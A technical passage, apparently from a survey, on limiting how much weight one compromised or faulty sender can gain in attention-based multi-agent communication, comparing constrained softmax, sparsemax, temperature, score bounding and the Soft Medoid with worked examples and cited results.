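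Atarashi and colleagues tried learned score limits in image and text classification because they require less computation than bounds on the outputs, but found them less reliable. On one image dataset, limiting the scores raised the error from 38.9% to 44.3%, while bounding the outputs left it unchanged.

### Sparse weights and minimum weights

Constrained softmax gives every sender some weight, including those with nothing relevant to say. Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins (2018), in *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, propose constrained sparsemax, which combines a ceiling with sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring inputs a weight of exactly zero. It minimizes the squared distance between the weights and the scores:

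$$\min_{\alpha} \sum_i (\alpha_i - s_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le c, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

The solution is

$$\alpha_i = \max\{0, \min\{c, \; s_i - \tau\}\} .$$

The receiver subtracts one threshold $\tau$ from every score and clips each result to between 0 and $c$. A higher threshold gives a lower total, so the receiver can search for the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. With the running example and $c = 0.4$, a threshold of 1 gives weight only to sender 1, for a total of 0.4. A threshold of 0.6 puts senders 1, 2 and 3 at the ceiling, for a total of 1.2. Between these two thresholds the total is $0.4 + 2(1 - \tau)$, which equals 1 at $\tau = 0.7$. Senders 2 and 3 then get 0.3 each, and senders 4 and 5 get nothing.

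Malaviya and colleagues use an algorithm that finds the threshold in time proportional to $n$ by repeatedly testing the median of the remaining candidate values. The derivative with respect to a sender's score is $g_i - m$ if the sender's weight is strictly between 0 and the ceiling, and zero otherwise, where $m$ is now the plain average of $g$ over the senders with weights in that range. In the example, only senders 2 and 3 receive a gradient, whereas under constrained softmax every sender except sender 1 would receive one.

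Raising one score can only raise the threshold, so constrained sparsemax also meets condition 3 and has the same $2cR$ bound. The ceiling limits how sparse the weights can be. At $c = 0.4$, at least three senders must receive nonzero weight, even if the third is irrelevant.

Atarashi and colleagues extend constrained softmax with a minimum weight. Their function, box-constrained softmax, has the same objective but keeps each weight between a floor $a$ and a ceiling $c$. Every sender's weight is at the floor, at the ceiling, or at $e^{s_i}/Z$ in between. The algorithm sorts the senders, searches for the number that belong at the floor, and solves the ceiling problem for the rest, again in time proportional to $n \log n$. Multiplying by the function's derivatives during training takes time proportional to $n$. In the paper's timings, a version adapted to graphics processors ran 150 to 400 times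 faster than a general-purpose convex solver on inputs with 32 to 1,024 entries. A team of five is much smaller, so the choice of algorithm hardly affects running time.

A floor on every sender's attention weight also sets a ceiling. If each of $n$ senders has a weight of at least $a$, none can have more than $1 - (n-1)a$. With five senders, a floor of 0.15 limits each weight to 0.4.

| Rule | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Sender 3 | Sender 4 | Sender 5 |
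|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Constrained softmax, ceiling 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Constrained sparsemax, ceiling 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Box-constrained softmax, floor 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If sender 1 sends +1 and the others send −0.5, all three capped rules give an aggregate of 0.10, compared with 0.82 under softmax. The receiver still follows the scout, but by a small margin. The rules differ in which other senders gain weight. Constrained softmax raises the combined weight of senders 4 and 5 from 3% to 16%, which makes the aggregate less reliable if their messages are noise. Constrained sparsemax gives them no weight, even if one holds useful evidence that the scoring network underrated. The floor keeps every honest sender from dropping out, but it guarantees a compromised sender the same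 minimum, and in this example it gives senders with scores of 1 and 0 the same weight.

All these rules can also create ties, because two senders at the ceiling have equal weight even if one scored far higher. Atarashi and colleagues prove that a common ceiling above $1/(k+1)$ keeps the $k$ highest entries ahead of the rest. A ceiling of $c = 0.4$ therefore keeps the top two senders ahead of the others, though they may tie with each other. Only a ceiling above 0.5 always preserves a single leader.

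### What the published tests measured

None of the experiments in these three papers tested security. The inputs were words or class scores that no attacker had chosen, and the bounds served other purposes.

Martins and Kreutzer built constrained softmax for labelling the words of a sentence, for example by part of speech. Their model makes several passes over the sentence and is meant to give every word the same total attention. Each word starts with an allowance of one unit, and its ceiling on each pass is whatever remains. Average accuracy over 12 languages was 95.47% with constrained softmax, 95.43% with ordinary softmax and 95.39% for a tagger without any attention passes, so there was little for attention to improve.

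In a separate test of finding names in English text, replacing the learned attention with equal weights lowered the model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) from 88.0 to 87.5. Martins and Kreutzer also tried a softer alternative, subtracting a penalty from the scores of words that had already received attention. This stopped words from receiving too much attention but made the model less accurate.

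Malaviya and colleagues wanted to stop translation models from repeating some words and dropping others, so they gave each source word a credit based on how many target words it usually produces. The table gives their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation (higher is better).

| Attention | German–English | Japanese–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 29.51 | 20.36 | 29.67 |
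| Constrained softmax | 29.39 | 20.71 | 29.39 |
| Constrained sparsemax | 29.85 | 21.31 | 29.77 |

Constrained softmax did worse than ordinary softmax on two of the three language pairs, while constrained sparsemax did slightly better on all three. On German–English, constrained sparsemax also lowered the paper's repetition score from 3.37 to 2.67 and the share of dropped source words from 5.9% to 5.2%. On the other two pairs, an older method that gives the model a record of how much attention each word has already received beat constrained sparsemax on BLEU. The credits did not have to be precise, since a fixed credit of two units per word scored 29.66 on German–English, compared with 29.85 for credits predicted word by word.

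These credits limit total attention over time, so a word with a full unit of credit left can take all the weight in a single step. Applied to teammates, a credit would limit how often one sender can dominate, but a compromised sender could save its credit and use it when it would do the most harm. The $2cR$ bound requires the same ceiling $c$ at every step.

Atarashi and colleagues used bounds to correct classifiers whose confidence does not match their accuracy, learning one floor and one ceiling per classifier from held-out data. This reduced the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 24.3% to 7.0% on a 200-class image dataset and from 33.5% to 12.0% on a newsgroup dataset. Dividing all the scores by one fitted temperature instead reduced the errors to 2.6% and 6.3%, and combining the two methods did slightly better still. The bounds did not help an ImageNet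 classifier that was already slightly underconfident. A ceiling alone also helped on most datasets, but it reduced accuracy more often than a floor and ceiling together.

The tagging and translation results show that networks can train with a hard ceiling on attention weights without losing much performance on ordinary tasks. They are weaker evidence of how much a ceiling would hurt a multi-agent team with a scout, because a tagger returns to each word on later passes, while a receiver may have to act immediately on a message that only one teammate could send.

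### Where the excess weight goes

In the running example, a ceiling of 0.4 reduces sender 1's weight by 0.48. Constrained softmax and constrained sparsemax give that 0.48 to the other senders, even though the scoring network rated them less relevant. A designer may prefer to give it to the receiver's own observation, or to an empty slot that contributes a vector of zeros.

The simplest method clips each softmax weight at $c$ and puts the remainder in the slot. With no attack, this preserves more of the scout's message. The scout's weight is 0.40, the other senders keep their small softmax weights, and the aggregate is 0.34 instead of 0.10. But the other senders' weights still come from the original softmax, so a compromised sender can make them arbitrarily small.

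Suppose sender 5 raises its score from 0 to 9. Ordinary softmax then gives it a weight of 0.99 and the scout 0.007. Clipping lowers sender 5 to 0.40 but leaves the scout at 0.007, because the excess 0.59 goes to the slot. The honest teammates still have almost no weight, even though the attacker is within its ceiling. Under constrained softmax, the scout keeps its full 0.40 because the weight above sender 5's ceiling goes back to the honest senders, starting with those that score highest.

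The next table compares the rules before and after the attack. Before the attack, sender 5 scores 0 and sends −0.5, like the other guessers. After the attack, it scores 9 and sends −1.

| Where the excess goes | Scout's weight before | Scout's weight after | Aggregate before | Aggregate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, so no excess | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.82 | −0.99 |
| Other senders (constrained softmax) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
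| Empty slot, filled after clipping | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.39 |
| Empty slot with its own score of 4 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

The receiver turns west in every row because the attacker and the mistaken guessers together outweigh the scout. The rows differ in how far the attacker can move the aggregate.

Clipping into a slot also invalidates the $2cR$ bound, because the slot gains weight when the attacker raises its score, which violates condition 3. Suppose four honest senders have equal scores and all send +1, while the attacker starts with almost no weight, so the aggregate is close to +1. If the attacker then raises its score far above theirs and sends −1, the aggregate falls to about −0.4. This change of about 1.4 exceeds $2cR$, which is 0.8. In general, one sender can move the aggregate by up to $(1 + c)R$ under this rule.

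Giving the excess weight to the receiver's own observation can produce a worse result. If that observation points to −1, the aggregate falls from +1 to −1, the full $2R$. The receiver is still relying on evidence that no teammate controls, which may be acceptable for a car that can see most of the junction. But a unit that depends on an overseer to find the enemy would have to act without that information, at a time the attacker chooses.

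A slot can absorb excess weight without breaking the guarantee if the receiver includes it in the calculation from the start. The receiver gives the slot a score, exempts it from the ceiling, and runs constrained softmax over the senders and the slot together. Malaviya and colleagues do this with an extra token at the end of each source sentence. They added it so that their bounds would always leave room for a valid set of weights, but the design also suits a receiver under attack, because raising a sender's score can no longer raise the slot's weight. The $2cR$ bound therefore holds again. The last row of the table uses such a slot with a score of 4. The aggregate stays at 0.36 when nobody attacks, and the scout still has a weight of 0.28 when sender 5 attacks.

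The receiver has to compute the slot's score from its own state alone. Otherwise, a teammate could send a message that raises the score, which would shift weight to the slot and suppress the other teammates' messages. A high slot score also always reduces the weight on honest teammates, so the designer has to decide how much the receiver should rely on them when their scores are moderate.

A fixed reservation is simpler. The receiver assigns a constant share $w_0$ to its own observation and applies constrained softmax to the remaining $1 - w_0$. No message can change $w_0$, so the bound is unaffected. In the running example, with $w_0 = 0.2$ and an observation that contributes nothing, the aggregate is 0.20 before the attack and −0.06 after it. The scout's weight falls only from 0.40 to 0.36.

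Without any slot or reservation, constrained softmax guarantees the honest senders a combined weight of at least $1 - c$ against one attacker, which is 0.6 here. The honest sender with the highest score receives at least the average share, or 0.15 with four honest senders. Honest senders with low scores have no such guarantee. In the attack above, sender 4's weight drops from 0.08 to 0.03.

### When the ceiling is below 1/n

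The optimization problem has no solution when the ceiling is below $1/n$, and software may not report this. With two senders and a ceiling of 0.4, the four-step procedure fixes both weights at 0.4 and leaves no sender to receive the remaining 0.2, which typically causes a division by zero. The algorithm of Martins and Kreutzer, followed as written, returns 0.4 for each sender without warning, so the aggregate is 20% too short.

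Senders that the receiver has masked out, for example because they are out of range, do not count towards $n$, even if they are still in the list of scores. When too few senders are left, a receiver without a slot has to raise its ceiling to $1/n$, which raises the bound on one sender's influence to $2R/n$. With one sender left, the bound is $2R$, so an attacker who can jam the other teammates removes the protection entirely.

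A slot exempt from the ceiling solves the problem because it can take any weight that the senders cannot. Even if only the compromised sender is left, its weight cannot exceed $c$. Reserving a fixed weight $w_0$ lowers the minimum ceiling to $(1 - w_0)/n$ but does not remove it. If five senders share half of the weight, the ceiling can be as low as 0.1. At that ceiling, one sender can move the aggregate by at most 0.2, half of what equal weights would allow without the reservation. The honest senders' messages, including the scout's, shrink in the same proportion.

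## Why sparse attention and temperature do not cap weight by themselves

Sparse attention drops weak senders from the aggregate, and a higher temperature makes all the weights more even. Under either of these common changes to softmax, a sender that keeps raising its score can still take nearly all the weight. Temperature does cap the weight if the receiver also bounds the scores, but the temperature needed for a given cap then depends on the number of senders.

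### Sparsemax and the entmax family

Constrained sparsemax adds a ceiling to an existing function. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define that function, sparsemax, as a projection:

$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{\alpha} \sum_i (\alpha_i - s_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

The $n$ scores form a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the possible weight vectors form a flat region, a triangle for three senders. Sparsemax returns the point of that region closest to the scores in straight-line distance. This point often lies on an edge or a corner, where some weights are exactly zero.

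The receiver can compute it in four steps:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $1 + k\,s_{(k)} > s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)}$.
3. Set the threshold $\tau = (s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)} - 1)/k$.
4. Give each sender the weight $\max\{0, s_i - \tau\}$.

With the scores 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the test in step 2 holds for $k = 1$ because $5 > 4$, but fails for $k = 2$ because $3 < 5$. The threshold is therefore 3, and the weights are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Softmax gave sender 1 a weight of 0.88, so in this example sparsemax limits that sender's weight less than softmax does.

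Under sparsemax, a sender gets all the weight once its score leads the next-highest by 1, whatever the size of the team, because the test for $k = 2$ then fails. Under softmax, a lead of 1 gives a weight of only 0.40 over four tied senders and 0.05 over 49. Smaller leads also get more weight under sparsemax than under softmax. If sender 1's score were 1.5 instead of 4, its weight would be 0.67 under sparsemax and 0.38 under softmax.

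Softmax and sparsemax belong to one family, called entmax, which Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced for translation and similar tasks. Every member chooses the weights that maximize

$$\sum_i \alpha_i s_i + H_\beta(\alpha),$$

where $H_\beta$ is an entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights spread. (The paper writes the parameter $\beta$ as $\alpha$.) The first term favors high-scoring senders and the second favors even weights. At $\beta = 1$ the entropy is Shannon's and the result is softmax. At $\beta = 2$ the entropy is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ and the result is sparsemax. For any $\beta$ above 1, the weights have the form

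$$\alpha_i = \max\{0, \; (\beta - 1)s_i - \tau\}^{1/(\beta-1)},$$

and the top sender takes everything at a lead of $1/(\beta - 1)$.

| $\beta$ | Lead that takes all the weight | Sender 1's weight in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | None, but the weight approaches 1 | 0.88 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (sparsemax) | 1 | 1 |

No choice of $\beta$ produces a cap. The entropy term has a maximum, but the first term grows without limit as a sender's score rises, so a high enough score always outweighs the benefit of even weights. A cap is a constraint on the maximization, so it holds however high the score is.

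### What zero weight is good for

Sparsemax gives zero weight to any sender that scores at least 1 point below the highest score. If an attacker can't score above $M$, it has no effect on the aggregate whenever an honest sender scores $M + 1$ or more, however many false names the attacker uses. The same holds for 1.5-entmax when an honest sender scores $M + 2$ or more.

This can happen if the receiver computes scores from something the sender doesn't control, such as a distance it measures with its own sensors or a role assigned before deployment. It can also happen when a fault damages only the part of a message that carries the value. Neither condition is safe to assume in TarMAC, because the sender computes both key and value from the same hidden state, so a faulty sensor can corrupt both.

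If the attacker can't influence the scores, sparse attention helps more as the team grows. Suppose one scout has a score of 4 and 49 other senders have scores of 0. Softmax gives the scout a weight of 0.53 and the others a combined 0.47, so their noise makes up almost half of the aggregate. Sparsemax gives the scout all the weight. A sender with zero weight also can't do harm by sending a very large value, as long as the software skips that value instead of multiplying it by zero. In floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity is undefined, and one undefined entry would spoil the whole aggregate.

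An attacker that controls its key gains from sparsity. If sender 5 raises its score from 0 to 5 in the running example, softmax gives it a weight of 0.71 and the scout 0.26. Sparsemax gives sender 5 all the weight, so the scout's message does not reach the policy. Sparsemax therefore has $c = 1$ in the influence bound, as softmax does.

Sparsity can also hinder training. The derivative of a surviving sender's weight with respect to its own score is $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the number of senders with nonzero weight. When only one sender survives, the derivatives of all weights with respect to all scores are zero, so the step provides no gradient for shifting weight to another sender. Under softmax, the corresponding derivative in the running example is 0.11.

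Sparse attention's effect on accuracy varied in tests on language tasks, none of which included a hostile sender. Peters and colleagues trained models to inflect words, such as producing "drawn" from "draw". With 1.5-entmax in the output layer, accuracy was 94.4% for both softmax and 1.5-entmax attention and 94.1% for sparsemax attention. With softmax in the output layer, sparsemax attention lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.0%.

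A zero weight also doesn't show that the receiver ignored a teammate's information. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers whose attention covers hidden states, each of which mixes information from many words. They measured how evenly the words influenced each hidden state, on a scale where 1 means that all words matter equally. One type of network scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax on movie reviews. Even when the attention weights were sparse, the researchers did not find a small set of influential words. Likewise, when a team exchanges several rounds of messages, a receiver can give a compromised teammate zero weight and still take in its claim through an honest agent that heard it earlier.

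### Raising the temperature

The temperature $T$ divides every score before softmax:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} .$$

TarMAC already divides its scores by $\sqrt{d}$, which acts as a temperature of 4 for keys with 16 entries, and $T$ divides them again. A high $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a $T$ close to zero gives almost all the weight to the top sender.

At $T = 4$, the weights in the running example are 0.37, 0.18, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.14, which looks like a ceiling of about 0.4. But if sender 1 raises its score from 4 to 12, its weight goes back up to 0.81. To reach a weight $w$ against $n - 1$ senders that score 0, a sender needs a score of

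$$T \ln \frac{w(n-1)}{1-w} .$$

In a team of five, a softmax weight of 0.9 requires a score lead of 3.6 at $T = 1$ and 14.3 at $T = 4$, if the other four scores are equal. Because the score is proportional to the key's length, making the key four times as long cancels a temperature of 4. Sparsemax has the same weakness, since dividing its scores by $T$ only raises the lead needed to get all the weight from 1 to $T$.

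Honest training can also cancel the temperature. In *MultiMax*, Zhou, Fritz and Keuper (2024) compared temperatures for an image classifier. In one version, accuracy was 79.9% at $T = 1$, 79.5% at $T = 10$ and 5.1% at $T = 0.1$. A likely reason accuracy barely fell at $T = 10$ is that the network can learn larger queries and keys, which restore the differences that the temperature shrinks. A designer who sets $T = 4$ before training may therefore get the same concentrated weights as at $T = 1$, and should measure the weights after training.

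### Bounding the scores

Temperature gives a real guarantee once every score lies between $-B$ and $B$. A sender's weight is greatest when it scores $B$ and all the others score $-B$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{-B/T}$ gives

$$\alpha_i \le \frac{e^{2B/T}}{e^{2B/T} + n - 1} .$$

Softmax already ensures that raising one score never raises another sender's weight, so the $2cR$ bound holds with this share as $c$. To enforce a chosen ceiling, set the right-hand side equal to $c$ and solve for $T$:

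$$T = \frac{2B}{\ln \dfrac{c(n-1)}{1-c}} .$$

The formula works for any $c$ between $1/n$ and 1. As $c$ approaches $1/n$, the logarithm approaches zero and the required temperature grows without limit.

| Senders | Largest share at $B = 1$, $T = 1$ | Temperature for a ceiling of 0.4 at $B = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 6.95 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

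The limit falls quickly as the team grows, so a temperature that suits one team size can be badly wrong for another. If a designer sets $T = 2.04$ for five senders and the team grows to 50, a scout can get a weight of at most 0.05. If the designer sets $T = 0.57$ for 50 senders and only five remain in range, one of them can get a weight of 0.89. So the receiver should recompute $T$ at every step from the number of senders it currently hears.

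Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a looser version of this limit. No weight exceeds $\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/T}$, where $\delta$ is the spread (the gap between the highest and lowest score). They treat the falling share as a defect. When they trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, its attention picked out the right item at those sizes but spread out in larger sets.

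*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) finds the same problem in a card game, where a layer with hand-set weights must find the two table cards that complete a set with a third. A temperature tuned for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, and one tuned for 32 failed at 256 or more. The sharpness needed to single out one candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as does $1/T$ in the formula above. Both papers respond by sharpening the attention, in Mohsenvand's case all the way to zero temperature. That helps a receiver find a scout in a large team, but it also gives all the weight to an attacker with the highest score.

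Scores in ordinary trained models vary too much for the limit to protect a small team. When Veličković and colleagues ran a file of about 4,000 tokens through the language model Gemma 2B, the spread of scores averaged 5.7 across its attention heads. At that spread and $T = 1$, the largest possible share is about 0.07 with 4,000 inputs but 0.99 with five. That average comes from ordinary text, and an attacker would choose its key to widen the spread.

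### Ways to keep scores in range

The receiver can rescale the query and every key to length 1. The dot product of the query with each key is then the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) analyzes an attention variant that does this and then multiplies the cosine by a fixed factor, which plays the role of $1/T$. An attacker can still reach the maximum score by pointing its key in the query's direction, but lengthening the key does not raise the score.

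The receiver has to do the rescaling itself, since a compromised sender can skip it. It should also drop the division by $\sqrt{d}$. With 16-entry keys, that division would limit the scores to between −0.25 and 0.25 and the top share among five senders to 0.29, not far above the 0.20 that equal weights give.

If the receiver derives keys from incoming messages with its own matrix, limiting the length of the messages is enough. Veličković and colleagues show that the spread is at most

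$$2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\max_i \|x_i\| ,$$

where $y$ is the vector that produces the query, $x_i$ is message $i$, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the most that the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. Layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a vector's entries, limits both lengths if it comes right before the matrices. The remaining factors don't change after training, so the designer can compute the bound once for the finished network.

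Soft-capping leaves the keys unchanged and replaces each score $s$ with $B\tanh(s/B)$, which stays close to $s$ for small scores and levels off at $\pm B$. With $B = 1$, the running example's scores become 1.00, 0.76, 0.76, 0 and 0, and the softmax weights become 0.30, 0.24, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.11. The scout's weight is now only 0.06 higher than that of two senders whose original scores were 3 points lower. Training can partly restore the gap by pushing uninformed senders' capped scores towards $-B$, but the training signal is weak because the function is almost flat at a score of 4, with a slope of about 0.001.

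The receiver has to bound scores from below as well as above. If it only caps scores at 1, and four honest senders score −5, an attacker with a score of 1 still gets an attention weight of 0.99.

### Entropy penalties

A designer can also encourage even weights during training by adding a penalty for low entropy to the loss. Using natural logarithms, the softmax weights in the running example have an entropy of 0.52 nats, and five equal weights have 1.61 nats. The penalty pushes the network towards smaller differences between scores.

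The penalty acts only on the messages that occur in training. Once training ends, nothing in the receiver limits the score of a new key. If the penalty has halved the length of the network's queries, an attacker can send a key twice as long.

A minimum entropy that the receiver enforces at every step would limit the top weight, but it would also rule out some weights that are within the ceiling. With five senders, an entropy of at least 1.505 guarantees that no weight exceeds 0.4. The weights that constrained softmax returns at $c = 0.4$ would fail this requirement because their entropy is only 1.44, even though none of them exceeds 0.4. A penalty may still be useful alongside a ceiling, because a network that rarely puts much weight on one sender loses less when the ceiling takes effect.

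### Two results about robustness

Nair proves that softmax weights can't change faster than the scores by more than a fixed factor. In every $\ell_p$ norm (the usual family of distance measures),

$$\|\text{softmax}(s/T) - \text{softmax}(s'/T)\| \le \frac{1}{2T}\,\|s - s'\| ,$$

and no smaller constant works for all scores. Mathematicians call such a factor a Lipschitz constant. Many earlier papers had assumed it was 1 at $T = 1$, and one had reported 1/4.

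The result limits the effect of noise in the scores. If one sender's score changes by $\delta$, the absolute changes in all the weights add up to at most $\delta/(2T)$. Half of that total is the sender's own gain or loss, so its weight changes by at most $\delta/(4T)$. At $T = 1$, an error of 0.1 in a score moves the sender's weight by at most 0.025.

But a replaced message can change the score by any amount. If sender 5 raises its score from 0 to 7, the theorem limits the change in its weight to 1.75, which is no restriction because a weight can't change by more than 1. The theorem also doesn't cover values, which a sender can flip without changing any weight. Nair's experiments tested small random perturbations of the scores in image models, language models and game-playing policies. The ratio of weight change to score change reached 0.4999 in GPT-2 and never exceeded the proven limit.

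*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) also uses "robustness", but to describe average error. Demir and Doğan study models that learn a task from examples in their input. For linear regression with a simplified form of softmax, they derive the temperature that minimizes the expected squared error when the test data differ from the training data. This temperature rises with the variance of the inputs and with the noise in the examples. In tests of the language model Llama2-7B on science questions, the best temperature also rose as more of the examples carried wrong labels.

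This suggests that a moderately higher temperature may help a team when many messages become noisy at once, but it doesn't show how to limit one hostile sender. In the formula, noise has less effect as the number of examples grows, because independent errors average out. A compromised sender that can get nearly all the weight prevents that averaging, and it can choose its message after the designer has fixed the temperature.

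### Flattening every difference or only the largest weights

The next table compares the rules on two sets of scores. In the first, sender 1 dominates. In the second, senders 1 and 2 score 1, the others score 0, and no softmax weight is above 0.4. The bounded-score row cuts scores off at $\pm 1$ and uses $T = 2.04$, which together guarantee that no weight exceeds 0.4. The temperature of 3.53 lowers sender 1's weight to 0.4 in the first case but does not guarantee that limit for other scores.

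| Rule | Scores 4, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Scores 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.88, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 |
| Sparsemax | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, 0 |
| Temperature 3.53 | 0.40, 0.17, 0.17, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 |
| Bounded scores | 0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 |
| Constrained softmax, ceiling 0.4 | 0.40, 0.22, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 |

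In the second case, no sender has too much weight, so the ceiling changes nothing, but the higher temperature still flattens the weights. In the first case, sender 2 has 2.7 times the weight of sender 4 under both softmax and the ceiling, but only 1.3 times at the higher temperature. Bounded scores reduce the scout's weight the most, because a sender reaches the guaranteed maximum of 0.4 only when everyone else scores −1.

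A receiver could instead search at every step for the lowest temperature that keeps the top weight at or below $c$. This enforces the ceiling, but it lets an attacker control the temperature. Suppose senders 1 and 2 score 10 and send +1, senders 3 and 4 score 0 and send −1, and sender 5, which is compromised, scores 0 and sends +1. With $c = 0.4$, the search gives a temperature of about 5.6, and the aggregate is 0.73. Sender 5 then raises its score to 1,000 and sends −1. The temperature rises to about 1,000, the four honest senders each get a weight of about 0.15, and the aggregate falls to −0.40. This change of 1.13 is more than the 0.8 that $2cR$ would allow, because senders 3 and 4 gained weight when sender 5 raised its score. With constrained softmax, the aggregate also starts at 0.73 but falls only to 0.20, so it stays positive.

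MultiMax comes closer to a ceiling by using different temperatures for different ranges of scores. It compresses differences between high scores and stretches differences between low ones, so several relevant inputs can share the weight while irrelevant ones get little. Zhou and colleagues report that it raised image classification accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over softmax. In the running example, dividing the part of each score above 1 by five turns sender 1's score of 4 into 1.6 and gives it a weight of 0.40. But the compressed score still grows with the original. If sender 5 raises its score to 16, the compressed score is 4, and sender 5 gets a weight of 0.83.

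Bounded scores do guarantee every honest sender a minimum weight, which a ceiling alone does not. With five senders, $B = 1$ and $T = 1$, that minimum is 0.033, whatever the others send, whereas constrained softmax alone can let a low-scoring sender's weight shrink towards zero. A receiver can get both protections by bounding the scores and then applying constrained softmax, which never lowers a weight that is below the ceiling. The score range should be wide enough for a scout to stand out. At $B = 2$ a scout can outweigh an uninformed sender by a factor of 55 before the ceiling applies, compared with 7.4 at $B = 1$, but the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.005.

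## Lowering a message's weight when it disagrees with the others

The limits described so far are the same whether a message agrees with the others or contradicts them. A receiver can instead compare the messages and give less weight to any that lie far from the rest. This approach comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data is bad. A receiver that uses it can almost ignore a lone attacker, but it will also almost ignore an honest teammate who has seen something the others haven't.

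### The influence function and the breakdown point

Statisticians describe the effect of bad data in two ways. The influence function gives the effect of a small amount of contamination at one point. Write $t$ for the estimator, $F$ for the distribution of honest messages and $\delta_x$ for a distribution that puts everything on the message $x$. Then

$$\text{IF}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{t\big((1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon\,\delta_x\big) - t(F)}{\epsilon} .$$

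The influence function of the mean is $x$ minus the mean of $F$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from that mean. A robust estimator has a bounded influence function. Some estimators, called redescending, have an influence function that returns to zero for very remote messages.

The breakdown point, which is $1/n$ for the mean, describes how much contamination an estimate can survive. If $X$ is a set of $n$ messages and $\tilde X$ is a copy in which an attacker has replaced $m$ of them, the breakdown point is

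$$\epsilon^* = \min_m \left\{ \frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde X} \|t(X) - t(\tilde X)\| = \infty \right\} .$$

The best possible value is about one half for any estimator whose output shifts or rotates the same way when all the messages do.

Neither measure is sufficient for a designer. If the receiver limits every value's length to $R$, the aggregate can never move by more than $2R$, so it never breaks down in this sense. The influence function describes the effect of a tiny share of the data, but one sender in five supplies 20% of it. The next table therefore fixes four messages at 0 and shows the aggregate as the fifth varies. The ceiling column assumes that the fifth sender gets the maximum weight of 0.4. The last column uses the Soft Medoid, a redescending rule.

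| Fifth message | Plain mean | Ceiling of 0.4, $R = 10$ | Soft Medoid, $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 3.6 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 20.00 | 4.00 | under 0.01 |

Under the ceiling, a more extreme message has a larger effect until its length reaches $R$. Under the Soft Medoid, the effect peaks at 0.28 and then falls as the message gets more extreme, so an adaptive attacker has the most effect with a moderately extreme message of about 3.6.

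### The Soft Medoid

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, developed the Soft Medoid for graph neural networks, in which each node combines vectors from its neighbors much as a receiver combines messages. The medoid of a set of messages is the one with the smallest total distance to all the others. Choosing it outright would train poorly, because only the chosen message would receive a gradient. The Soft Medoid instead takes a weighted average, with weights from a softmax over the negative total distances:

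$$w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-D_j/T}}, \qquad D_i = \sum_j \|v_j - v_i\| .$$

Suppose four senders report 0 and one scout reports 10. Each message of 0 has a total distance of 10, and the scout's message has a total distance of 40. With $T = 10$, the exponentials are $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and $e^{-4} = 0.018$, so the scout's weight is

$$\frac{0.018}{4 \times 0.368 + 0.018} = 0.012 .$$

The scout's message gets a weight of 0.012, compared with 0.2 under a plain mean, so the aggregate is 0.12 instead of 2. An attacker who reports 10 gets the same weight, because the formula uses only the positions of the messages, not keys. A sender can therefore gain weight only by moving its message closer to the others.

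The breakdown point is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, which is three out of five here and approaches one half in large teams. To see why, suppose that $m$ compromised senders all report a distant point $p$ while the honest senders all report 0. An honest message then has a total distance of $mp$, and a compromised one has $(n-m)p$. The ratio of a compromised weight to an honest one is

$$e^{-(n - 2m)\,p/T} .$$

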